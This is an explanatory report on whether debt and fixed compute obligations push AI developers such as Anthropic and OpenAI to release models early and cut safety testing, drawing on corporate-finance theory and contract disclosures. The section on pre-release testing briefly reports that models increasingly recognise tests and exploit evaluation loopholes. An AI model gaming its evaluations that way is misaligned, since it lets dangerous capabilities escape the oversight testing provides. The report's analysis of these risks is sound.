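# Debt, fixed compute obligations and the pressure on AI developers to release and monetize quickly

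## The question and the financial terms it depends on

AI developers are companies that train frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX) are the best known. Training these models and running them for customers takes enormous amounts of computing capacity, or compute. Developers have promised suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars for it, and they must pay much of that whether or not they use the machines. Many suppliers have borrowed to build the capacity they promised. The question is whether these obligations lead developers to release models sooner than they otherwise would, press harder for revenue, and test less for safety.

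Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its accounts in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, and they show that its compute obligations are more fixed than its revenue. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported that about 80% of its revenue in the first half of the year came from business customers who pay by use. Many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice, while Anthropic owes its cloud suppliers much of the agreed sum however little it uses. Revenue also depends on new models. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of a recent quarter's revenue. A delayed model therefore reduces Anthropic's income without reducing what it owes for compute.

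### How a developer pays for computing

Chips and data centers take time to arrive, so a developer orders them before it knows what customers will want. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that compute bought at short notice "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) points out that a developer turns customers away if capacity arrives late, and pays for idle machines if demand is slow to arrive.

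A developer can raise money through equity, meaning the sale of shares. Shareholders have no right to repayment on any date, but they expect growth, and those who bought at a high valuation expect a lot of it. Equity can therefore put pressure on a developer even if it has no creditors.

A developer can also borrow, and it then owes debt service, the interest and principal due on a fixed schedule. Financial leverage is the share of a company's funding that is debt, so a company with $60 million from shareholders and $40 million in loans has leverage of 40%. Much of Anthropic's borrowing was in convertible notes, which Muppidi and Hirsch, in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, describe as debt that later turns into shares. The interest rate on some of these notes depends on revenue. Under a deal with the chip company Broadcom, Anthropic may issue notes at 9% interest to cover lease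 payments, and the rate rises to 13% if it misses agreed revenue conditions, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026).

Developers get most of their compute through cloud contracts, though, renting machines that a supplier owns. In a take-or-pay contract, the buyer pays for a minimum amount whether or not it uses it. Mint's *Explained* describes such a contract between Anthropic and Amazon. Anthropic agreed to a minimum total spend through April 2036 and must cover any shortfall with a "true-up" payment. It can cancel only if Amazon materially breaches the contract.

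Leases work similarly. A separate company borrows, buys the chips and rents them to the developer for a set number of years. One such company, which leases Google's chips to Anthropic, carries about $35 billion of debt. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, capefearadvisors had to piece that figure together from the filings of four other companies. Take-or-pay minimums and non-cancellable leases make up a developer's fixed compute obligations.

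Finally, other companies may build and finance whole data centers because a developer has promised to use them. OpenAI has relied heavily on this. In 2025 its partners were on course for almost $100 billion of borrowing tied to it, while OpenAI had little debt of its own, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI partners amass $100bn debt pile to fund its ambitions*. A senior executive spoke of using "other people's balance sheets". For the site in Abilene, Texas, the investment firm Blue Owl and the builder Crusoe set up a joint company that borrowed about $10 billion from the bank JPMorgan. The software company Oracle leases the site for 17 years, with its rent repaying the loan, and sells the capacity to OpenAI. Leverage alone is therefore a poor measure of the pressure on a developer, since lenders depended on OpenAI's business even though it had little debt.

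### Why a take-or-pay contract resembles debt

A hypothetical developer needs $100 million of compute a year and spends another $30 million on staff. It could sign a five-year take-or-pay contract at $100 million a year. It could borrow $400 million at 8% to buy the machines and repay about $100 million a year for five years, not counting electricity. Or it could rent by the hour at a rate 20% higher. In a good year, its revenue is $180 million. In a bad year, customers use half as much and revenue is $90 million.

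| Way of paying | Cash left in a good year | Cash left in a bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Take-or-pay contract | 180 − 30 − 100 = $50m | 90 − 30 − 100 = −$40m |
| Loan | 180 − 30 − 100 = $50m | 90 − 30 − 100 = −$40m |
| Hourly rental | 180 − 30 − 120 = $30m | 90 − 30 − 60 = $0 |

The contract and the loan produce the same shortfall in a bad year, and both make a delay more expensive. Suppose another month of safety testing loses the developer $9 million in sales. If it rents compute by the hour, it saves the $6 million of compute those sales would have used, so the month costs it $3 million. With the contract or the loan it saves nothing, and the month costs the full $9 million. Tom's Hardware noted that Anthropic manages its compute as a single pool for every purpose. Machines left idle by a delayed model can therefore train the next one, which has some value but doesn't bring in cash to cover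 that month's payment.

Compute obligations differ from debt in a few ways, the clearest being that some can be cancelled. SpaceX also rents computing to Anthropic, and either side could end the original agreements on 90 days' notice, according to the passage of SpaceX's prospectus reproduced in Willison (2026). A borrower cannot cancel a loan this way because it has already received the money. A customer also generally does not owe the full fee for machines that never arrive. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reported that roughly a quarter of Anthropic's total disclosed commitments is subject to termination rights or to preconditions such as financing, facilities and regulatory approval.

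The consequences of default also differ. If Oracle stopped paying for Abilene, JPMorgan would take the land and the data center but have no claim on Blue Owl or Crusoe. A cloud supplier already owns its machines, so it can shut off an unpaid account, rent the capacity to someone else and pursue the developer for the rest of its minimum commitment. That could be worse for a developer than losing a building, because without the machines it has no product to sell.

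### Commitments, run rate and cash

News reports often add fixed compute obligations to planned compute spending, which is everything a developer says it will spend, including sums it is not yet contractually bound to pay. For this reason, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warned against treating one widely quoted total for Anthropic as a measure of fixed liabilities. A developer is obliged to pay only the fixed part. It can shrink its planned spending, but an announced plan can still create pressure because the developer has to show investors how it will pay.

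Income figures can mislead in a similar way. A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* converts the company's annualized $65 billion to about $5.4 billion a month. Over the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic booked $33.2 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The two figures can both be right for a company growing that fast, but it can pay suppliers only with money it has received.

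Cash burn is the cash a company spends beyond what it takes in, and it can differ greatly from the reported loss. Anthropic lost $80.7 billion on paper in the first half of 2026, nearly all of it because its convertible notes and similar instruments rose in value along with the company. Yet it had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and held $131.7 billion, according to figures the blogger thezvi collected in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That puts its burn to date at a little over $9 billion. Financial distress, in which a company may be unable to make its payments when due, depends on cash and due dates and hardly at all on a paper loss like this one.

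### What testing before a release involves

Before offering a model to users, a developer tests whether it could help people do serious harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack or building a biological weapon. The developer also tests whether the model misbehaves without being asked to, for example by deceiving its operator or overstepping the limits of a task, and whether skilled people can break its safeguards.

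Some of these tests run automatically and finish in hours, but others are hard to speed up. Specialists have to write the tasks and read long transcripts, and outside testers need access to something close to the final model. Rare failures also take many runs to find. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on each independent run, testers need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. When testers find a fault, the developer retrains the model or adds a filter, and some of the tests have to start again.

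Testing models before release has also become harder. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Developers learn less from tests that models can recognize, so designing useful ones takes more effort.

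Two documents let outsiders see part of this. In a system card, a developer reports a model's safety tests and their results. A safety framework is the developer's published policy on which results call for safeguards, a delay or a halt. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. One threshold in Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", and Rijo reported that the company told investors in November 2026 that it might meet this threshold imminently. But thresholds leave room for discretion, and Anthropic acknowledges that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. If money affects safety at all, it can influence a judgement call more easily than a decision governed by an explicit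 rule.

### The claim as a chain

The worry about debt and compute contracts is that fixed obligations create a need for cash, which pushes developers to release earlier or monetize more aggressively. Earlier release would leave less time for testing, and less testing would let more harm through. Any of these steps can fail, so each needs its own evidence.

An obligation does not create an urgent need for cash if the company already has plenty. At the end of June 2026, only two non-bank companies held more cash than Anthropic, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026), and its reserves exceeded the $70.7 billion that its November filing showed as due within a year. But Anthropic's annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its commitments, according to the same article. Any strain would therefore come later, though executives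 who expect it may act on it now.

A company that needs cash can sell shares or cut research before it changes a launch date. The law may also give its directors some discretion. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes as a duty to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated public purpose. That status can excuse a board for forgoing revenue, but the company must still pay Amazon.

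Pressure to monetize is separate from pressure to release early. A developer can raise prices, sell advertising or design a product to hold people's attention without changing its release dates, and any resulting harm can occur even if the developer skips no tests.

An earlier release date does not always mean less testing either, because a developer can start testing sooner, hire more testers or release to a few vetted customers first. A developer may also cut tests without moving the date. Skipping a test leads to harm only if the test would have found a problem and the developer would have acted on the result. Much of that harm may fall on people who have no stake in the company. Economists call it risk-shifting when owners choose a riskier course and keep the gains while creditors or outsiders bear part of the losses.

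Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denies that the chain describes his company. After its shares began trading in November 2026, he promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and deployment and not to bend to business pressure, in a message reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He added that the company's stronger financial position strengthened its resolve. The company does not yet have a record of keeping this promise. His remark about resolve also suggests that finances do matter, since a weaker financial position would presumably make caution harder.

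### Other reasons to release quickly

Competition is the most serious rival explanation, because it would give even a developer with no debt or compute contracts a reason to hurry. Yeni Şafak reported that none of the leading developers has held the top of the market for long, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September 2026 after OpenAI made a fivefold price cut in July. Anthropic also conceded that its safety measures could slow it relative to competitors without them.

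Ambition can also push developers to move quickly. In his message after the listing, Amodei recalled losing his father to a disease that later became curable. Someone who reasons from an experience like that has a motive for speed that doesn't come from creditors.

Scarce compute is a less obvious cause of hasty releases. Anthropic says that customers want more than it can serve. A model that does the same work on fewer chips relieves that shortage as soon as it goes on sale, and prolonged testing ties up machines that paying customers could use. Weak regulation, finally, allows hasty releases more than it motivates them. Bengio and colleagues report that most risk management is still voluntary and that a few jurisdictions are starting to write some practices into law.

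These explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | When testing should shrink | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Financial obligation | As payments, refinancing or revenue conditions approach and cash runs low | Developers with few obligations and ample cash cut tests just as often |
| Competition | Around rivals' launches | Tests shrink when no rival is close |
| Ambition | At technical milestones, whatever the finances | The hurry eases once new funding arrives |
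| Scarce compute | When demand outruns capacity | The hurry persists after new capacity opens |
| Weak regulation | Where no law requires tests | Binding rules leave practice unchanged |

The explanations are hard to separate. Anthropic told investors that it competes for compute with richer companies, many of which build rival models, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Competition is therefore part of the reason it signed its compute contracts, and those contracts may be one way competition affects its release dates. Comparing developers that face similar competition but have different finances would help, as would comparing a single developer's conduct before and after it raised a large sum. Internal records of why executives chose a release date would be better evidence than either comparison. Timing alone proves little, because developers launch models and sign compute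 deals so often that some launch will always closely follow some deal.

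## What economic theory predicts about debt, fixed costs and safety

In 1958, Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller showed that a company's total value does not depend on its mix of shares and debt if there are no taxes or bankruptcy costs. They assumed that the company would earn the same income whatever it owed. Jensen and Meckling (1976) challenged that assumption in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, arguing that debt changes what owners want from their company, and therefore what the company does and earns. Much of the later theory about how debt affects a company's care builds on this argument. The classic papers contain little about safety and nothing about AI, so applying them to a model launch requires some interpretation.

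### How debt can reverse a release decision

The owners of a company have limited liability, which means they can lose no more than they invested. Jensen and Meckling observed that nobody would lend $100 million to a firm whose owner had invested only $10,000. Jensen and Meckling compared such an owner to someone playing poker with borrowed money. He would have a strong incentive to bet on long shots, because he would keep most of the gains and his lenders would bear most of the losses.

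The same logic can apply to a launch. Suppose a developer has finished a model. If it tests the model fully, it earns $110 million for certain. If it releases early, it has an 80% chance of earning $130 million, because it reaches customers sooner, and a 20% chance of earning only $20 million, because a serious fault emerges. The table shows the owners' expected payoff, in millions of dollars, under three sets of finances.

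| Developer's finances | Full testing | Early release | Owners prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debt | 110 | 0.8 × 130 + 0.2 × 20 = 108 | Testing |
| Owes 100 | 110 − 100 = 10 | 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 0 = 24 | Early release |
| Owes 100, holds 150 in cash | 110 + 150 − 100 = 160 | 0.8 × 180 + 0.2 × 70 = 158 | Testing |

In every row, early release gives the company a lower total value than testing first. In the second row the owners still prefer it, because creditors bear most of the loss if the release fails. Creditors collect their full 100 after testing but can expect only 84 after early release. The owners gain 14, the creditors lose 16, and the company's total value falls by 2. Jensen and Meckling derived the general result that the owners' gain equals the creditors' loss minus the fall in the company's total value.

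A little debt would not have this effect. With no cash in hand, the developer risks default once it owes more than 20, but its owners prefer early release only once it owes more than 30. Between those figures, the creditors' possible losses are too small to make the gamble worthwhile for the owners. If the developer owes 100, holding 70 in cash is enough to remove the owners' preference for early release. But if the owners can pay that cash out to themselves before the debt falls due, the second row applies again.

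### When a fixed payment changes nothing

In the third row the developer still owes 100, yet testing beats early release by 2, the same margin as with no debt, because the payment is subtracted from the value of both options. A developer that owes a cloud supplier $5 billion this year, and will certainly pay it, owes that sum whether it launches in March or in June. The size of a commitment is therefore a poor guide to the pressure it creates. An executive may still feel that expensive machines must bring in enough revenue to justify their price, but that is a mistake in reasoning, which a developer could correct without renegotiating its contracts.

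A fixed payment does affect the decision if the company might default on it, as in the second row. It can also matter if new funding depends on the release. Suppose the developer has no debt and can pay all its current bills, but needs to sell shares next quarter, and investors will pay more if the model is already on the market. If the higher price is worth 5 to the existing owners, early release is worth 113 to them and testing is worth 110, so the developer releases early.

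Prepaid capacity that would otherwise stand idle also changes the decision, because delaying a launch saves nothing on compute, as in the earlier comparison with hourly rental. This effect doesn't depend on the size of the annual fee.

However, a developer with idle machines can run thousands of extra automated tests at little cost, while one with full data centers must turn customers away to do so. Prepaid capacity therefore gives developers a reason to rush mainly when testing has to wait for people rather than machines.

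### Testing as an investment that creditors may collect

Safety work costs money now and brings benefits later, so it is an investment. Myers's *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing* (working paper 1976, published 1977) explains why a heavily indebted company passes up good investments. Creditors collect first, so the owners put in money only when the result is worth more than the cost plus the debt, rather than whenever it is worth more than the cost, as they would without debt.

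Suppose a developer owes 100 next year and its business will be worth only 60. Repairing its safeguards would cost the owners 20 and raise the value of the business to 95. The repair is worth making because it adds 35 and costs 20, but the creditors would receive the entire gain and the owners would be 20 poorer. The owners would pay for the repair only if it raised the value of the business above 120. Myers included maintenance, staff training and research in the spending that debt can discourage in this way, and safety teams and test development belong in the same category.

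Myers's theory predicts that an indebted developer would have less reason to invest in anything, including training new models and advertising them, so it might launch fewer models. Jensen and Meckling's theory predicts instead that it would gamble on risky projects. In *Doubling Down on Debt*, Perla, Pflueger and Szkup model a company with existing debt and find that it invests too much if it can sell new investors a claim on whatever would be left in bankruptcy, since those claims dilute the old creditors. Economic theory thus leaves open whether an indebted developer builds too much or too little.

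According to Myers, debt distorts an investment decision only if it carries some risk of default and will still be outstanding after the decision. If the debt falls due earlier, the owners have by then either paid in full or handed the company to the creditors, and whoever then owns it gets the whole benefit of investing well. A payment due next week might still make executives desperate for cash, but that pressure comes from the difficulty of raising money quickly, which Myers assumed did not exist.

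Reputation is another asset that a company can run down. Suppose skipping tests saves a developer 10 this year, but customers eventually notice the faults and take away business worth 30. Without debt, the owners would keep testing. If creditors stood to collect 25 of that 30, the owners would be risking only 5 of their own to save 10. Maksimovic and Titman (1991), in *Financial Policy and Reputation for Product Quality*, showed that debt can, in some situations, make a firm's promises of high quality less credible, which lowers the firm's value.

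They also found an exception, which is that debt may make a firm's promise of quality more believable if its assets would sell for a high price in liquidation. That exception probably fits a company that owns data centers better than a developer that rents most of its computing and whose main assets are its models and staff.

Customers have their own reasons to care about a supplier's finances. Jensen and Meckling gave the example of people who bought large computers and depended on the manufacturer for maintenance and new software. If the manufacturer had failed, they would have lost money, much as a bondholder would. A business that has built its products on one developer's models is in a similar position. If the business expects a financially struggling developer to let quality slip, it may switch to another, which makes the developer's finances worse.

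The way a firm is financed can also favour quality. *Product Market Efficiency* models a firm that can secretly cut quality to save costs. The firm has less reason to cheat if it relies on short-term outside finance, because most of the gain goes to the outside investors, whose claims rise in value. All of these reputation models depend on customers eventually discovering poor quality. Customers may plausibly discover that an AI model writes faulty code, but they may never notice that it would also help someone attack a stranger's network.

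### Harm that the company cannot pay for

When a company harms outsiders, the law can make it pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines what happens when it doesn't have enough money. A party with $30,000 treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability like one that creates $30,000, because it loses everything either way. Shavell also gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets, which might build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses and then spend too little on running it safely.

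In his model, a company chooses how much care to take, and more care makes an accident less likely. Suppose a precaution costs 5 and lowers the chance of an accident that would do 1,000 of harm from 10% to 4%. The precaution prevents 60 of expected harm, so it is well worth taking. Under strict liability, the company pays for any harm it causes, but it can't pay more than it has. If its assets are less than 1,000, the precaution reduces its expected loss by only 6% of those assets, so it will take the precaution only if it has more than about 83 to lose.

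A negligence rule works better here. Under that rule, a company that has taken proper care owes nothing even if an accident follows. Taking the precaution therefore removes the full 10% chance that the company loses its assets, so it will take the precaution if its assets exceed 50. This advantage depends on courts being able to determine what proper care was, which is difficult while methods of testing AI models are still changing.

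Debt makes the problem worse, because owners of an indebted company have less to lose. If the serious fault in the launch example also does 200 of harm to outsiders, for which the developer is liable, early release is worth 104 instead of 108 to the owners of a developer with no debt and no cash. For a developer that owes 100 and holds 150 in cash, the value to owners falls from 158 to 144, and testing is clearly better for them. For one that owes 100 and has no cash, the value stays at 24, because its owners would get nothing after a failure even without the liability.

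Insurance can restore some of the incentive to take precautions. Shavell found that an insurer able to check a company's precautions will charge a careful company less. If the insurer cannot check, coverage may make the company more careless. Companies with few assets also have little reason to buy coverage, because they would be paying premiums for losses that would otherwise fall on their victims.

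*When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* discusses conditions under which a company that cannot pay for the harm it causes takes too much care rather than too little. If an accident would bankrupt the company, it would lose the money it had not spent on precautions anyway, so its precautions come partly at the victims' expense. Overspending can occur only on precautions that make an accident less likely, not on those that only limit the damage. In theory, a company could therefore spend too much on pre-release testing, but not on capping how many people can use a new model.

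Debt makes less difference for the worst outcomes. An engineered pandemic could do more damage than any developer could pay for, even one with no debt. A richer developer has more to lose, and so more reason to be careful, but the most it could lose is still far less than the harm. Debt is likely to matter most for accidents that a financially healthy company could pay for but an indebted one could not.

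### Pressure from shareholders

Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, explained how concern for the share price can distort a company's decisions. He modelled managers who can raise this year's earnings by giving up more valuable earnings next year. They might sell an asset too early or stop spending on something that outsiders cannot see. Investors expect this and discount reported earnings accordingly. Managers still do it because investors would also discount an honest company's earnings, making the company look worse than it was. Stein compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each act sensibly and both end up worse off.

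He calculated how much managers would sacrifice. At the margin, the amount they will give up next year for one more dollar today is

(1 + r) / (1 − π) × (1 + πα / r)

Here r is the return that shareholders require, π is the fraction of their shares that managers expect to sell soon, and α is the weight that investors place on current earnings when they predict future ones. With r at 10%, π at 10% and α at 0.5, managers will give up to about $1.83 next year for an extra dollar now, compared with up to $1.10 if they cared only about the long run. Even a small concern for today's share price has a large effect because investors expect a good year to be followed by others.

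In this economic model, pre-release testing is vulnerable to cuts because outsiders see only part of it. A system card may list the tests a developer ran, but a reader cannot easily tell how many hours skilled people spent trying to break the safeguards. The pressure to cut testing is stronger on a company that has little cash and will soon need to sell new shares.

Stein expected the effect to be weaker in start-ups, because investors can learn little about a start-up's future from its current earnings. But investors in a young AI developer may watch revenue growth instead of profit. The same reasoning would then apply to growth, and the developer would be tempted to launch a product in time to raise the next reported figures.

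Stein acknowledged that the model is hard to test. Managers are most likely to cut spending that accounts do not show, so researchers who have studied debt and product safety in other industries have had to look for consequences such as accidents and recalls.

### Why debt might make a developer more careful

A decade after his paper with Meckling, Jensen argued that debt also has benefits. In *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986), he defined free cash flow as the cash left after a company has funded every project worth funding. Managers tend to spend it on growth anyway, since growth brings them power and higher pay. Debt forces them to pay out the cash instead, because creditors can take the company to court if they don't.

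Jensen's main example was the oil industry. Oil prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and oil companies accumulated cash just as they needed to shrink. They kept exploring, although by some estimates each dollar spent returned only 60 to 90 cents in value. They also bought retailers and makers of office equipment. Jensen credited the takeovers of the 1980s, which loaded the companies with debt, with stopping some of this spending.

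Applied to AI, this argument implies that debt could keep a cash-rich developer from building data centers and models of doubtful value. Slower expansion might also leave more time for safety. But Jensen said that debt matters less as a restraint on fast-growing companies with highly profitable projects and no spare cash, because they must keep returning to investors, who examine their plans each time. Young AI developers fit that description better than Google does.

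Stein also thought financial pressure might remove useful spending as well as waste. Managers often know more than the investors disciplining them, and they may cut useful spending that outsiders can't see. Reported costs would then fall, and an observer could mistake the cut for greater efficiency. A safety team is easy to cut in this way because outsiders can't readily see the accidents it prevents.

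Lenders also have reasons to want testing. In the worked example, they expect 100 from a tested model and 84 from an early one. If they foresee an early release, they will lend only 84 in return for a promise of 100. The owners then receive 84 from the loan and expect 24 from the business, for a total of 108. A believable promise to test would have brought them 110. Because the owners bear this loss themselves, they have a reason to accept conditions that restrict their choices. Myers compared such owners to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast before they passed the Sirens.

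Those conditions are difficult to write down. Jensen and Meckling thought that complete protection would require such detailed rules that lenders would practically have to run the company. Myers thought no sane lawyer would draft a contract requiring managers to "abstain from suboptimal decisions". A loan agreement could more easily require a named outside evaluator to finish its work before a launch, because a lender can check whether that happened. But lenders have no direct interest in anyone else's safety, so they have little reason to insist on finding a fault that would hurt strangers without threatening repayment.

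Managers may be more cautious than shareholders because they can lose their jobs in a bankruptcy. Jensen and Meckling noted that managers who are well paid, or whose skills suit only one company, have a reason to avoid risking bankruptcy even when the gamble would benefit shareholders. Grossman and Hart (1982), in *Corporate Financial Structure and Managerial Incentives*, developed a theory in which the threat of bankruptcy disciplines managers. Founders with large shareholdings have mixed motives, because they stand to gain from a gamble as owners but could lose their positions if it fails.

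Valuable future business is probably the strongest reason for an indebted developer to be careful. Suppose the company in the second row of the table also has future business worth G to its owners, which they keep only if the company survives. Testing is then worth 10 + G, and early release is worth 0.8 × (30 + G), so testing is worth more once G exceeds 70. A developer whose shares are worth many times its debts should therefore have little reason to gamble on early release, provided a serious accident would drive away investors and customers. If they would forgive an accident, or would abandon a developer for launching late, future business is a much weaker reason for care and may even encourage early release.

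### A race without debt

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model a race in which developers cut safety even though they have no debt. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster, so a level of 0.7 leaves a 30% chance of disaster for everyone.

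A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its enmity if a rival wins safely. Enmity measures how much the team minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 is just as happy for the rival to win, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level equal to the maximum capability divided by the product of the number of teams and their enmity, up to a limit of 1, which is complete safety. With a maximum capability of 1 and an enmity of 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If two teams have an enmity of only 0.5, they choose complete safety and the chance of disaster is zero.

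Disaster can become more likely when teams know more about one another. If all capabilities are public, the leader can maintain only as much safety as its lead allows, because otherwise the second team could overtake it by taking greater risks. With two teams and full enmity, the average lead is one third, so the average chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%.

The race model is much simpler than the AI industry, since it has one race with one winner, whereas real developers launch repeatedly and several sell their models at once. But it isolates a motive for taking risks that is unrelated to finance. Teams in the race take risks because they fear a rival will win, even though they would suffer the full harm of a disaster, whereas owners in the debt models take risks because someone else will bear part of the loss. A developer with no rivals would choose complete safety in the race model,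 but in the debt models it would still gamble if it were close to default.

The remedies differ as well. Suppose that in the worked example a rival may launch while the developer is still testing, which lowers the expected value of testing from 110 to 100. Early release, worth 108, is then better even without debt. Giving the developer 150 in cash raises the value of testing to 250 and of early release to 258, so early release is still better. An agreement or a law that slowed the rival too would help, but it would do little for a developer on the edge of default.

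New investment can have opposite effects on safety in the two kinds of model. If an indebted developer in second place receives new money, it is less likely to default, which in Jensen and Meckling's theory gives its owners more reason to test. But if it spends the money catching up with the leader, the lead shrinks, and in the race model the leader responds by lowering its own level of safety.

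## Who owes what: debt and compute commitments in contracts and accounts

Obligations matter most to a developer that might default or will soon need new funding, so the due dates and exit terms of its contracts are as important as the totals.

At the end of March 2026, OpenAI had no debt and less than $750 million of lease liabilities. It had spent $46 million on buildings and equipment that quarter, less than the software company Salesforce spent. But it had agreed to about $665 billion of future purchases, mostly of computing. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) takes these figures from The Information, whose reporters reviewed the company's financial statements.

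Under accounting rules, a company generally records a debt once it has received something and not yet paid for it. If it has agreed to rent machines in 2029, the agreement appears only in the notes to its accounts for now, because it hasn't received anything yet. A lease goes on the balance sheet on the day the tenant can start using the property or equipment.

Besides Oracle, Crusoe and Blue Owl, the partners that have borrowed to serve OpenAI include the computing rental company CoreWeave, the data center builder Vantage, and the Japanese investor SoftBank, which has a large stake in OpenAI.

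The large cloud companies depend heavily on a few developers. OpenAI and Anthropic together accounted for about half of the $2 trillion in orders that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle had not yet filled, according to The Decoder. OpenAI expected to spend about $45 billion on servers in 2026. At that rate it would take almost 15 years to pay for $665 billion of commitments, so its annual payments must rise steeply if the contracts are shorter.

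OpenAI filed its prospectus confidentially, so outsiders cannot check how much of the $665 billion it could cancel. Some of that sum probably overlaps with Stargate, a $500 billion data center plan whose cost OpenAI expects to share with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX. Adding the two totals could therefore count some computing twice.

### Anthropic's contracts

Anthropic has disclosed much more, because companies must file a prospectus called an S-1 before selling shares to the public in the United States. Tom's Hardware went through the October 26, 2026 version of Anthropic's filing deal by deal.

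Anthropic must spend at least $269.4 billion under its contracts with the three big cloud companies. The minimums are $114.5 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, and $44.9 billion with Microsoft between November 2026 and May 2033. Anthropic can end a contract only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach, though it can also drop Microsoft capacity that never arrives.

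The largest item is about $161.2 billion in rent, before interest, for equipment from Broadcom. The leases run for five years and cover Google's AI chips, called TPUs. Neither side can cancel them unless the other defaults.

The agreements with SpaceXAI, the SpaceX subsidiary formerly called xAI, are much easier to cancel. Anthropic may pay up to $120.5 billion through 2029, with payments reaching about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. But either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial commitment periods end in January and March 2027, so the contracts could end in late April and late June, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). Even if Anthropic paid the full rate from December through June, it would pay about $22 billion over those months, less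 than a fifth of the maximum.

Anthropic will rent Nvidia chips from two smaller companies, Nscale for up to $44.6 billion and Lambda for about $41.3 billion. Nscale can bill only for capacity that it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted. Either side can end $34.9 billion of the Lambda deal if Lambda doesn't secure the lease on its facility in time. Anthropic also expects to buy more than $20 billion of chips from Nvidia's competitor AMD, but it hasn't committed to a fixed dollar amount. It has reserved an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU capacity for delivery between 2028 and 2031, and its payments will depend on how much of that becomes available.

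Tom's Hardware estimated that Anthropic's five deals with the largest stated amounts would together cost an average of $103 billion a year after full delivery. SpaceXAI accounts for about $37 billion of that. Anthropic could therefore cut more than a third of this annual cost by cancelling with SpaceXAI, but it would lose the machines.

### Why the published totals differ

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from $417 billion to more than $900 billion. The totals are from different dates and differ in how they include cancellable and conditional deals.

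The $518 billion figure comes from a Reuters report on a confidential draft of the prospectus, which CNA published as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. It is the sum of $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, $161.2 billion for Broadcom, up to $84.5 billion for xAI and $20 billion for AMD. Without xAI and AMD, the sum is $413.7 billion, or 80% of the total, which matches the share that Anthropic described as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

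A month later, Tom's Hardware put the total at $782 billion to $807 billion. Most of the increase came from deals that the Reuters total had left out, namely Nscale, Lambda and the TPU reservation. The ceiling on the SpaceX agreements had also risen by $36 billion. This total mixes minimums, maximums and estimates, so Anthropic could pay considerably less without breaking any contract.

UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026), a summary of a Fortune article, put Anthropic's signed agreements at $417 billion, or $542 billion to $567 billion including the TPU reservation. UA.News dated the $417 billion to the end of 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the other disclosures. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments were then about $55 billion, and leases that had not yet begun came to about $50 billion. The $417 billion probably includes agreements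 signed in 2026.

On November 2, Anthropic reported $895.4 billion of commitments, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). Its table of contractual obligations, left blank in every earlier version, listed only $320 billion. Leases that have not yet begun probably explain much of the gap, since they had reached $321 billion by the end of June. Anthropic also estimated that it might pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements with no fixed dollar commitment. Neither figure includes these payments, which would take the total past $1 trillion.

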